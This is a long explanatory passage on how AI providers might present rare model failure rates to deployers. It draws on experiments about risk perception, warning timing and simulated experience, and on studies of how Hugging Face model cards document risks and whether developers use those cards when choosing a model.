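Slovic and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so a driver who leaves her seat belt off for one trip is almost certainly right that she won't need it. But an average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of at least one fatal accident is about 1%, and of at least one disabling injury about 33%.

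The researchers gave these figures to 79 people in Oregon, mostly students. One group read the chances for a single trip and the other read the chances for 40,000 trips. In the 40,000-trip group, 39% said they expected to wear a seat belt more often. In the single-trip group, four of 41 people (10%) expected the information to change their habits. Support for a law requiring seat belts or airbags was 78% in the 40,000-trip group and 54% in the single-trip group.

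The experiment can't show how much of this came from the longer period, because the single-trip group also read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". Some people may have just agreed with what they read. Participants also answered right after reading, and the researchers warned that good intentions might not last through thousands of safe trips.

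### What drivers did afterwards

Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, ran a larger test for the US Department of Transportation. They divided 285 people into eight groups. Five groups saw or heard an announcement that people make more than 45,000 car trips in a lifetime and that one in three will suffer a serious injury. One of the five heard it 16 times over the following month. The other three groups saw a film of crash survivors praising seat belts, a film about drunk driving, or nothing.

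Most people remembered the message. A month later, 87% of those who had heard it only in the first session picked the correct injury figure from a list, as did 97% of those who had heard it repeatedly. In the repeated group, 31% reported wearing a belt more often than before, compared with 17% of the single-session group and 6% of those who had seen nothing. Among those who had seen the drunk-driving film, which didn't mention belts, 14% reported the same, almost as many as in the single-session group.

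A parking attendant secretly noted who was wearing a belt when they arrived and left. Across all groups, belt use rose from 14.4% at the first arrival to 28.5% at the last departure, but it rose most among people who had seen no message, from 5.9% to 30.3%.

Schwalm and Slovic suggest that people may have noticed what the attendant was doing, or that the questionnaire alone made everyone think about the risk. Either could have hidden a real effect of the message, and with about 35 people in each group, only a large effect would have been easy to detect. The study therefore doesn't prove that lifetime figures fail to change behaviour, but it does show that relying on people's own reports would have been misleading, since they remembered the figure and said it had worked.

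Slovic and colleagues had already suggested laws or airbags in case persuasion failed. An airbag protects a driver who has never thought about the odds of a crash. Similarly, a provider could switch a safeguard on by default, so that the protection doesn't depend on how the deployer feels about the failure rate.

### A 1% flood and a 26% flood

A "100-year flood" is a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The name suggests that it comes once a century, but the chance of at least one in 100 years is 63%. Over a 30-year mortgage it is

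1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether the 26% figure leads more people to buy insurance than the 1% figure. They ran six online experiments with more than 9,000 people. In a typical experiment, each player had an imaginary house and savings worth $95 in total. Each simulated year, players could pay 45 cents to insure against a flood that would cost them $45. They played for 15 years without knowing when the game would end, and about one player in 100, chosen at random, received real money based on the results.

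The table compares people who saw the one-year chance with people who saw the 30-year chance. The figures are estimates for the first round.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Bought protection after seeing 1% | Increase after seeing 26%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain gamble, with no mention of floods | 1,076 | 58% | 11.7 |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15.2 |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over from year to year | 1,051 | 56% | 12.5 |
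| Flood insurance, with people from flood-prone US counties | 1,019 | 72% | 5.7 |
| Flood insurance, with five different periods | 1,081 | 56% | 17.3 |

The effect mostly lasted through all 15 rounds, but among people from flood-prone counties it disappeared in the round just after a flood. In the experiment with five periods, some people who had seen a 5-year or 10-year figure dropped their insurance once that many years had passed without a flood, apparently believing that the risk was over. A deployer given a yearly figure could make the same mistake after a year without a failure.

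Even a short period raised purchases. Describing the risk as a 5% chance over five years raised them by 14.1 points, and describing it as an 87% chance over 200 years raised them by 16.8, a difference small enough to be random variation.

These choices are better evidence than the Oregon students' stated intentions, because money depended on them. But each player had only a small chance of being paid, and had nothing else to spend the money on or pay attention to. Chaudhry and colleagues leave it to future field research to test whether the effect appears in real life. The smaller increase in flood-prone counties is a reason for caution, although people there were already more likely to buy insurance.

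### Three chemical plants

Restating a risk over a longer period may help a reader notice it, but she may still be unable to tell it from a risk ten times smaller. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, asked people about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Sunstein reports that people were willing to pay about the same on average for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. They also treated risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000 much alike.

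Each person saw only one of these risks. Most educated people would know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in 1 million if they saw both, but each looks small on its own. Showing the risks together doesn't fully solve the problem. In a study of road injuries that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more for a reduction in risk three times as large.

Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that readers need fairly rich comparisons. The useful ones placed scenarios along the probability scale, so that people could draw on their own feelings about how risky each scenario was. A single comparison such as "safer than driving" gives readers much less context.

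The owner of the booking company could build such a scale from her own records. Suppose customers miss 1 booking in 20, her receptionist used to double-book 1 in 1,000, and a power cut disrupts 1 in 50,000. She can then see that a phantom appointment rate of 1 in 10,000 is a tenth of the receptionist's error rate and five times the rate of disruption from power cuts. If the provider picks the comparisons instead, it can choose ones that make its product look good. Comparisons also work best between similar harms, since being rarer than a double booking doesn't make a leaked address acceptable.

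### Can a long enough period make any risk look alarming?

Any failure rate above zero adds up to near certainty over enough occasions, so a critic could make almost any product look dangerous by choosing a long enough period. The last experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues suggests that readers would only partly correct for this. They showed 2,303 people chances of a flood ranging from 1% to 87%, over either 10 or 200 years. Each extra percentage point of risk raised insurance purchases by 0.4 points when the period was 10 years and by 0.2 points when it was 200 years, so people gave the longer period some weight.

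But when the stated chance was below 50%, people behaved much the same whichever period they saw. A 26% chance over 10 years is about 3% a year, while 26% over 200 years is 0.15% a year. So people reacted similarly to yearly risks that differed by a factor of 20.

Stating a risk over a longer period can also lead people to buy overpriced insurance. In one experiment, the researchers raised the price of insurance to nearly three times the expected loss. Fewer people bought it, but showing the 30-year figure increased purchases by about as much as it did at the fair price. Some buyers may have had good reason to pay extra for security, but the figure didn't help people tell a cheap policy from an expensive one.

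Too much alarm also does harm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, give the example of people who avoid flying and drive instead, which increases their risk. The problem is worse when the outcome is frightening. In an experiment Sunstein describes, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the probability made far less difference to what they would pay. A deployer who pictures a customer's medical details on the internet may likewise disregard how likely that is.

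The best answer to the objection is to match the period to the decision. Two hundred years is too long for any homeowner, but 30 years suits a buyer who expects to keep a house for the whole mortgage. For a buyer who plans to move after 10 years, the right period is 10 years, over which the chance of a flood is about 10%.

A provider can also give both figures, which lets readers check one against the other. Chaudhry and colleagues tried this with people from flood-prone counties. Across all rounds, those who saw both the 1% and the 26% bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the 1%, and 2.2 points less often than those who saw only the 26%.

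### From one reply to a year of replies

Slovic and colleagues noted that drivers and safety officials often frustrate each other because each side is partly right. Drivers think about one trip, which has a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in a fatal accident, while officials think about all the trips in the country, then about 163 billion a year. At those odds, roughly 47,000 trips a year would end in a fatal accident.

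The owner of the booking company is like the official. Her assistant already gives about 2.92 million replies a year, so she can consider a large number of replies without imagining a distant future. The table applies the three chemical-plant risks to those replies, assuming that failures are independent.

| Failure rate per reply | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Expected failures in a year |
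|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 25% | 0.3, or one every three to four years |

The flood experiments tested figures like those in the middle column, but such figures are a poor guide at this volume. They are nearly the same in the first two rows, although one product fails ten times as often as the other. The expected count shows that difference. If each failure is a phantom appointment, the 29 expected in the first row are just under the 31 or so at which the calendar check pays for itself.

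A provider can't publish one yearly count that fits every deployer. At the rate in the first row, a shop with 20 conversations a day would expect only 0.3 failures a year, a hundredth of the booking company's count. The provider could instead publish the rate per reply, with yearly counts for a few typical volumes, so that each deployer can look up the volume closest to its own.

A year may also be the wrong period. It suits a budget or an insurance policy, but an owner deciding whether to use a model until its successor arrives in four months should plan for about 10 failures in the first row instead of 29.

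No study cited here tested deployers. The flood experiments also asked people about a single disaster to their own property, while the owner faces recurring small failures that affect her customers as well as her. She may find "29 a year" easier to use than "1 in 100,000", but nobody has tested whether it would lead her to choose the right safeguard.

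## What people learn from their own trials

The owner of the booking company has probably tried the assistant herself before she reads a failure rate. Suppose it fails on 1 booking in 1,000 and she types in 50 test prompts. The chance that all 50 go well is 0.999^50, or 95%, so she would most likely see no sign of the 730 phantom appointments she would later get each year.

A trial of 50 prompts is good at catching common failures. It would reveal a 1-in-10 failure 99.5% of the time, but a 1-in-100 failure only about 40% of the time. If all 50 tests are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate. Few people would work that out for themselves, and experiments suggest that people give too little weight to rare outcomes they have seldom or never seen.

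### Reading the odds and sampling them

Psychologists distinguish a *decision from description*, in which people have read what could happen and how likely it is, from a *decision from experience*, in which they know only the outcomes they have seen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents read that figure. Doctors know it too, but most have also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure, so parents and doctors may disagree about the vaccine even though both know the figure.

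Hertwig and colleagues tested this with 100 students in Haifa, each of whom faced three of the six choices below. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each press showed a random outcome from that option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one option to play for real money, at 2 cents a point.

| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
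|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third row is the closest to a deployer's decision, because paying 3 for certain is like buying a safeguard. Most students who had read the odds paid, and most of those who had sampled gambled instead. In every row, the students who read the odds chose as if the rare outcome was more likely than it was, and those who sampled chose as if it was less likely. Only the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance.

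The students typically pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times for each option. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven presses 48% of the time. In the sampling group, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the third row, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent outcomes also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

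"Rare" in this experiment meant a chance of between 2.5% and 20%, far higher than a tail failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, nearly every deployer would see no failures in their own trials, like the students who never saw the loss.

### How much of the gap comes from small samples

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 datasets from experiments of this kind, with more than 6,000 participants. On average, choices from description and experience differed by 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. The gap was much smaller when both options were gambles.

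Small samples were the largest cause. People who could stop whenever they liked typically drew 20 outcomes, and in 36% of trials at least one possible outcome never appeared.

But small samples can't explain the whole gap. When experimenters made people draw 100 times, or arranged the draws to match the true odds, the gap still averaged 14.8 points. That average comes from a different set of studies, so subtracting it from the overall gap wouldn't show how much small samples contribute. Wulff and colleagues also picked out people who happened to have seen outcomes in roughly the right proportions. In five of the six problems with enough data, these people still chose differently from those who had read the odds.

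*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) also found a gap that small samples couldn't explain. An owner whose trial showed the true failure rate might therefore still give it too little weight.

For a deployer who saw no failures in 50 prompts, the main problem is probably the small sample, since they have no observed failures to underweight. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* reports that the gap for unlikely outcomes disappeared when experimenters told people which outcomes were possible, including any they hadn't drawn. A provider that doesn't know how often its model invents a booking may therefore still reduce the problem by telling deployers that it sometimes does.

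### A warning after 50 safe choices

Deployers often have both a provider's warning and their own clean record. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, studied whether the order matters. Participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents, while the other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half of the participants got a warning with the exact odds before they started, and the others got it after 50 choices, along with a note that the risk had been there from the beginning.

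The table shows how often people chose the risky button in the last 50 rounds, when both groups had read the same warning.

| Version | People | Early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saw only what their own button paid | 62 | 44% | About 63% |
| People saw what both buttons paid | 67 | 53% | 80% |
| Any loss stayed hidden until the end | 46 | 46% | 71% |
| People only watched outcomes for the first 50 rounds | 60 | 77% | No clear difference |

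The difference in the first version could be chance, but the second and third versions give stronger evidence. In both, everyone had the same facts by the halfway point and had seen the same safe outcomes, so the order in which they learned them should not have mattered.

Habit explains part of the result. People tended to repeat their recent choices, and those who got a late warning had been pressing the risky button for 50 rounds. Habit accounted for most of the difference just after the late warning, but its effect faded quickly. Over all the later rounds, Barron and colleagues attribute 70–90% of the difference to people giving more weight to a warning that arrived when they were first deciding.

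The risky button paid 11.5 cents a press on average, so the late group wasn't making a costly mistake, and a company that could absorb the losses would do better to choose that button. But when Barron and colleagues fully described both buttons to another 50 people, who had no practice rounds, only about a quarter chose the risky one. An early warning therefore moved people closer to the choice they would make from a full description, though not all the way. Such a warning could also lead a deployer to pay for a check that costs more than it saves.

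Barron and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern in the use of cisapride, a stomach drug. After the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning in 1995, use fell by 17% among new patients and rose by 2% among repeat users. The groups weren't randomly assigned, and repeat users may have had more reason to stay on the drug. Still, this fits the wider finding that FDA warnings affect new prescriptions more than existing ones.

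### Have later experiments agreed?

*Better early than never*, the largest later test, supports warning people before they gain experience. In its three experiments with 1,037 people, written odds influenced choices more when they came before experience than after it.

Other results are less consistent. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey (2020), in *Timing of descriptions shapes experience-based risky choice*, also found that descriptions had less effect after long experience. But the pattern reversed when people could see what the other option would have paid, as they could when Barron and colleagues found their 27-point difference. A conference abstract by Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, reports that the amount of earlier experience made no difference and that warnings could even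 increase risk-taking. The case for early warnings is therefore reasonable but not settled, and the size of the benefit probably depends on what feedback people get.

Warnings can also draw attention to a tempting option. In *Warning* (2026), Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues predicted that a warning would backfire at first if people probably wouldn't have considered the risky behaviour without it. They also expected the behaviour to become more common with experience if it seldom led to a loss. Their experiments, one of which involved risky clicks, supported both predictions. Similarly, telling deployers not to use a model for medical notes might give the idea to a company that hadn't thought of it.

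Delay may weaken a warning too. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), people who had just seen an advertisement with a side-effect warning bought less of the product. Two weeks later, or when delivery was three months away, they bought more than people who had seen only the benefits.

### Simulated experience

If people respond strongly to what they see for themselves, a provider could let them sample a risk safely. The review *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* suggests that experience can sometimes make a risk feel more real than a description does.

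The best evidence on professionals comes from Germany, where doctors often prescribe strong opioids for long-term pain despite little evidence that the drugs help. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists to either a table of benefits and harms or an interactive simulation of how outcomes for 100 patients changed over a year of treatment. Both formats improved the doctors' estimates by similar amounts. Nine months later, the doctors who had used the simulation reported prescribing fewer opioids and increasing drug-free treatments more than those who had seen the table.

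A parallel trial with 300 pharmacists showed more clearly that understanding and action can differ. In *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues (2021) asked how many patients in 100 would get substantial pain relief from long-term use. The correct answer was 41, but the pharmacists' average guess was about 84. The average fell to 67 among those who saw the table and to 73 among those who used the simulation. Although the simulation group was less accurate, they later reported a greater change in the advice they gave to patients.

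Neither trial checked what participants actually prescribed or recommended. About three in ten doctors had dropped out by the nine-month survey, and the pharmacist trial had only 133 participants. The simulation also differed from the table in several ways, such as showing how outcomes changed over time, so something other than the sense of experience may have changed behaviour. The harms affected 6 to 65 patients in 100, which makes them easy to show in a simulation of 100 people.

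Simulated experience doesn't always make people more cautious. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (2013) compared numbers, sampled outcomes, graphs and a combined "risk tool" for explaining investments. People who used the combined tool put more money into the risky fund.

Even a faithful simulation can fail to show a rare failure. If each press of a button shows one conversation and the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the owner could press it 50 times and again see nothing wrong. She would need about 3,000 presses for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. It would be better for each press to show a month of her own traffic. At 1 failure in 10,000 conversations, an average month would include about six phantom appointments. Some simulated months would have three and others ten, which a single yearly figure doesn't show. This idea is untested, and the simulation would be no more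 accurate than the failure rate the provider put into it.

### When one failure looks like many

About one owner in 20 would see a failure in a 50-prompt trial. Her observed failure rate would be at least 2%, or 20 times the true rate. If the assistant had shown her another customer's details, she might well give up on a product that would have been useful to her.

Wegwarth and colleagues note that doctors can react this way when a patient has a rare but severe side effect. But the alarm may not last. Barron and colleagues cite a review that found that accidents and disasters had surprisingly short-lived effects on their victims, for example on their seat-belt use after a crash.

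Examples that a provider selects can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's story of a model that deleted the wrong three virtual machines makes the failure easy to picture but doesn't show how common it is. A provider could put the count next to the example: "This happened in 4 of 40,000 test bookings." In *Better early than never*, seeing a rare event while sampling didn't affect the choices of people who had already read the odds, so stating the rate first might keep a deployer from being reassured by a clean trial or alarmed by an unlucky one.

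### Where to put the rate

The implications for AI providers are inferences from laboratory choices made mostly by students and other volunteers playing for small sums. The professionals studied were doctors and pharmacists, not people choosing software.

The experiments suggest that deployers should see the failure rate before they enter their first prompt in a *sandbox*, a test area where mistakes do no harm. If the rate appears only in a contract or a launch checklist, they would see it after weeks of safe results. The sandbox could also display a message that puts the results in context as they accumulate, such as "You have run 50 prompts with no failures. A trial this size would miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts 95% of the time."

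Warnings need different timing in demonstrations, because the audience watches without making decisions. When people in the experiment by Barron and colleagues watched the first 50 rounds without choosing, those who had been warned early later chose the risky button 77% of the time. A provider should repeat the failure rate when the customer is deciding whether to buy or launch, even if the salesperson mentioned it at the start.

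Providers sometimes discover a failure only after release, too late to warn deployers before they start using the system. The deployers who have used it longest without seeing the failure may then be the hardest to persuade of the risk, which strengthens the case for turning on a safeguard by default.

A deployer's own experience eventually becomes more useful, but how soon depends on how many conversations it handles. At 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, the booking company would get about two phantom appointments a day and would soon notice if it checked the calendar. A shop with 20 conversations a day would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures in its first 30 days.

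## Whether model cards change which models people choose

A provider could put a failure rate in the model card so that deployers see it before they start using the model. Researchers have studied what cards contain more often than what people do after reading them. Most cards contain nothing about risks. Better cards help some people give fuller reasons for choosing a model, but there is little evidence that they lead people to choose a different or better model.

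### What most cards leave out

Most studies of model cards use Hugging Face, a website for sharing and downloading models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Most cards had a section on how the developer trained the model, but few covered the model's limits or test results.

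| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only about 27% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all model cards, and these were usually averages over a whole test set. Among the most popular models, nearly nine in ten limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model wasn't intended for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't give deployers a failure rate they can multiply by their exposure.

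By July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that only 14% of them had any section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections repeated another card's text word for word. There were only 2,672 different risk sections.

Copying the risk section from another model's card is sometimes reasonable. Developers often make a new model by further training an existing one, and the new model may share many of the original's weaknesses. But further training can also create new ones. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which some retrained models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic content. A deployer who read a copied risk section would not learn about this increase.

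Popular models now seem to have fuller cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In January 2026, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety information. The 75.2% figure doesn't show a rise from 14%, because Chae and colleagues covered only popular models and searched for keywords instead of whole sections.

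The safety information was often a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Many cards didn't explain how the developer tested the model or which failures appeared. How much a card covered depended on which company made the model and hardly at all on how many people downloaded it, so heavy use alone doesn't seem to push developers to document more.

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models and found them unsure what they could feasibly measure, whether the available tests captured a model's real risks, and who should document risks that depend on how someone else uses the model. Uncertainty about who is responsible is a particular problem for the booking company, because the provider may leave testing for phantom appointments to the deployer while the deployer assumes the provider has done it.

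### Thirty-two hours of reading

The largest providers publish far more about their models than a non-expert deployer could reasonably read. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, counted about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards. Reading them all would take nearly 32 hours at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or about two hours each, and a deployer comparing suppliers would need to read several.

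Even a deployer with time to compare model cards would struggle to do so. Campsie and colleagues point out that providers often run different tests, or run the same test with different settings. Scores on some familiar tests are also so close to the maximum that small differences mean little.

Campsie and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, tried to fit the most useful parts of this material onto cards like Pokémon trading cards. *Model Cards* had 28 of them by late November 2026. The one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a capability score of 99, lists reasoning, mathematics and agentic work as strengths, and notes that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. The owner of the booking company could read that in a minute, but she couldn't use the score to estimate how many appointments the model would invent. Free Systems also invites readers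 to look for gaps in what providers report, which could at least prompt her to ask a supplier for a missing figure.

A large deployer can write summaries for its own users. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university, wrote its own model cards. They cover each model's limits, privacy implications and recommended uses, and users see them when choosing a model.

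### Do better cards increase downloads?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects real use. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes. The researchers added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged, to subtract any general change in downloads.

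| Batch | Models that got a card | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | No clear change |

Downloads rose by an average of about 12% across all 42 models. Nearly all of the increase came from the second batch, which showed a large effect, while the first showed none. The second batch had only 16 models, so a surge in downloads of a few could explain much of the increase.

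Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads. A holiday should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group.

Even a reliable increase in downloads wouldn't show that people had made better decisions. A new card might attract users by explaining what the model does and how to install it, but a good warning should deter people for whom the model is unsuitable. If Whisper's card had persuaded medical companies to use something else, Whisper's downloads would have fallen, and that might have been a success. To judge the decisions, researchers would need to know what people used each model for and which alternatives they had rejected.

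The result is mildly encouraging for providers, since detailed cards didn't drive users away on average. But the experiment added cards to poorly documented models and didn't test publishing an unflattering failure rate, so it doesn't settle whether disclosing such a rate would lose a provider customers.

### Readers who couldn't tell what the model did

A model card can't help people choose a model if they don't understand the card. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Interactive Model Cards* with 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The analysts read the Hugging Face card for a model that labels text as positive or negative.

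Almost half of the participants couldn't correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into categories but didn't know which, and one mistook the training data for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were still unsure. A deployer who misunderstood a model this way couldn't judge whether a failure rate on the card applied to its own product.

The researchers then showed the analysts an interactive card. It described the model's purpose in plain language at the top and hid technical details until the reader opened them. Readers could type in their own sentences, upload data and see how well the model worked on different groups of examples. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

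The comparison favoured the interactive card, because everyone saw it second and got a demonstration first. Nobody had to choose a model, although one analyst imagined opening six or seven cards at once to rule models out. Another would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if the information took much effort to find. That is long enough to read about 150 words, so providers should put a failure rate near the top if they want readers like this to see it.

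Interactive cards could also give false reassurance about rare failures, as any short trial can. A related problem came up when Crisan and colleagues interviewed ten experts about an early design. One expert thought the model did well on a certain group of examples, but reconsidered after noticing how few there were. The finished card displays a warning when a result comes from a small group.

Warnings about misuse were less successful. One analyst asked how a reader was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Two others worried that more guidance on ethics and safety could create a false sense of security.

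### A risk report for a hiring tool

Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG to draft better risk sections. It searches existing model cards and 649 reported AI incidents for problems with similar models, and a language model rewrites the results as a list. Each risk comes with an example of a use it could affect and a way to reduce the risk. The researchers based the design partly on sessions with 16 developers, one of whom said few people would read a whole section of text.

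In the first experiment, 50 developers considered using a language model to help with hiring. The model would either rank applicants' pre-interview assessments or answer questions about their CVs and help filter them. The developers had to write an email asking their manager to approve the model, with the reasons for using it, its risks and ways to reduce them. Each developer read and rated the risk section of an existing model card and a RiskRAG report on a different model, in random order.

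| Statement about the report | Existing card (1 to 5) | RiskRAG (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| It covers a wide range of risks | 3.40 | 4.46 |
| It offers clear ways to reduce risks | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| It explains risks in a way that is easy to understand | 3.75 | 4.17 |
| It is relevant to the task | 4.04 | 4.27 |

Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, even though one of RiskRAG's main aims was to match risks to particular uses.

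The experiment shows which report developers liked, but not whether either report would change a decision. The task was to ask for approval, so even developers with serious doubts about the model had to argue for it.

### Choosing between two models

Rao and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 38 developers, 40 software interface designers and 37 media professionals had to choose between models. One task was to pick a model to describe photographs for a media company's web pages. The other was to pick one to subtitle broadcasts, choosing between Whisper large-v3 and Canary, a speech model from Nvidia.

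1. Participants read short descriptions of both models, chose one, explained why and rated their confidence.
2. They read about a real incident involving a similar task. In the photograph task, a program had labelled a Black couple as gorillas. In the subtitling task, one had invented violent language, particularly during long pauses.
3. They read risk reports on both models and chose again, with a new explanation and confidence rating.

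Each person did one task with the risk sections of the original cards and the other with RiskRAG reports. The researchers had selected models with similar strengths and risks, so neither choice was clearly right. Three of the researchers then counted the risks and remedies in each final explanation and rated its quality.

| Group | Preferred RiskRAG | Were explanations better with RiskRAG? | Changed model after RiskRAG | Changed model after the original cards |
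|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 58% | Yes, on all three measures | 82% | 76% |
| Designers | 63% | Yes, on risks and quality | 70% | 62% |
| Media professionals | 70% | No clear difference | 73% | 73% or more |

How much a group liked RiskRAG was a poor guide to whether its reasoning improved. Media professionals liked it the most, but their explanations didn't clearly improve, while developers liked it the least and improved on all three measures. Part of that improvement may have come from copying, since RiskRAG gave people more risks and remedies to repeat. The scorers agreed closely, but they had helped to create RiskRAG.

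The format made little difference to which models people chose. The gap between 82% and 76% of developers is two people, and the gap between 70% and 62% of designers is three.

Most participants changed models whichever report they had read. The experiment can't show how much the risk sections contributed, because everyone had also read about an incident and been asked to reconsider, and either may prompt people to switch. No group read about the incident without a risk report. Switching also isn't an improvement if the two models are equally suitable.

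Rao and colleagues conclude, mainly from what participants wrote, that RiskRAG made people more cautious. Some participants said they would train their staff or test the model for bias. One designer wrote, "I'll proceed cautiously", which is still a decision to use the model. Participants did not have to pay for a safeguard or run the tests they proposed.

Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading the risk reports. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with the original cards, but the difference could be due to chance. Some loss of confidence was probably appropriate, because the two models were about equally good.

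RiskRAG ranks risks but gives no failure rates. A risk ranks higher if it affects more of the four example uses in its report, or if it has already caused a reported incident. A failure that affected all four uses once in a million replies could rank above one that affected a single use once in a hundred. Phantom appointments might rank near the bottom, because they affect only products that make bookings. Rao and colleagues present the ranking as a simple first method, since researchers don't agree on how to measure the impact of AI risks.

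The study also suggests that vague cards can reduce trust in a provider. One developer felt that a traditional risk report was "actually hiding information about its risks". The patients in Sydney who disliked "likelihood unknown" reacted similarly, although that phrase openly admits the uncertainty. A provider may therefore lose some trust whether it admits that it doesn't know how likely a risk is or describes the risk vaguely.

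### What developers check before they choose

People at work may not read a model card as closely as participants in an experiment do. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is a study of people who build software on models that others have trained. The researchers interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

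The developers knew that models fail, and 87% of those surveyed rated a model's reliability as very or extremely important, while 78% said the same of harmful or biased output. But much of their checking came after they had chosen a model. Of the 16 people interviewed, 14 described testing for failures, but only five described studying information about a model's risks beforehand. Three described working out which users or information might be sensitive. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers' checks while preparing a project and selecting a model are often inadequate.

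This conclusion is based mostly on the interviews. The survey covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so it left out these early checks. Some interviewees may also have made checks that they didn't mention.

The developers' explanations help to show why a better card might not be enough:

- **Reputation.** Half of the interviewees relied on companies to have taken precautions. One said of choosing Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".
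- **Poor documentation.** This tied with staff shortages as the highest-rated problem in the survey, at 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee said that published test results often didn't match the project's task.
- **Lack of people, time and money.** About 82% of survey respondents agreed that they had too few staff, and 74% that they lacked money or time.
- **Lack of tests and knowledge.** About 85% agreed that suitable tests were missing, and 86% that gaps in technical knowledge were a problem. One interviewee said that no metric could show whether a model was safe enough.
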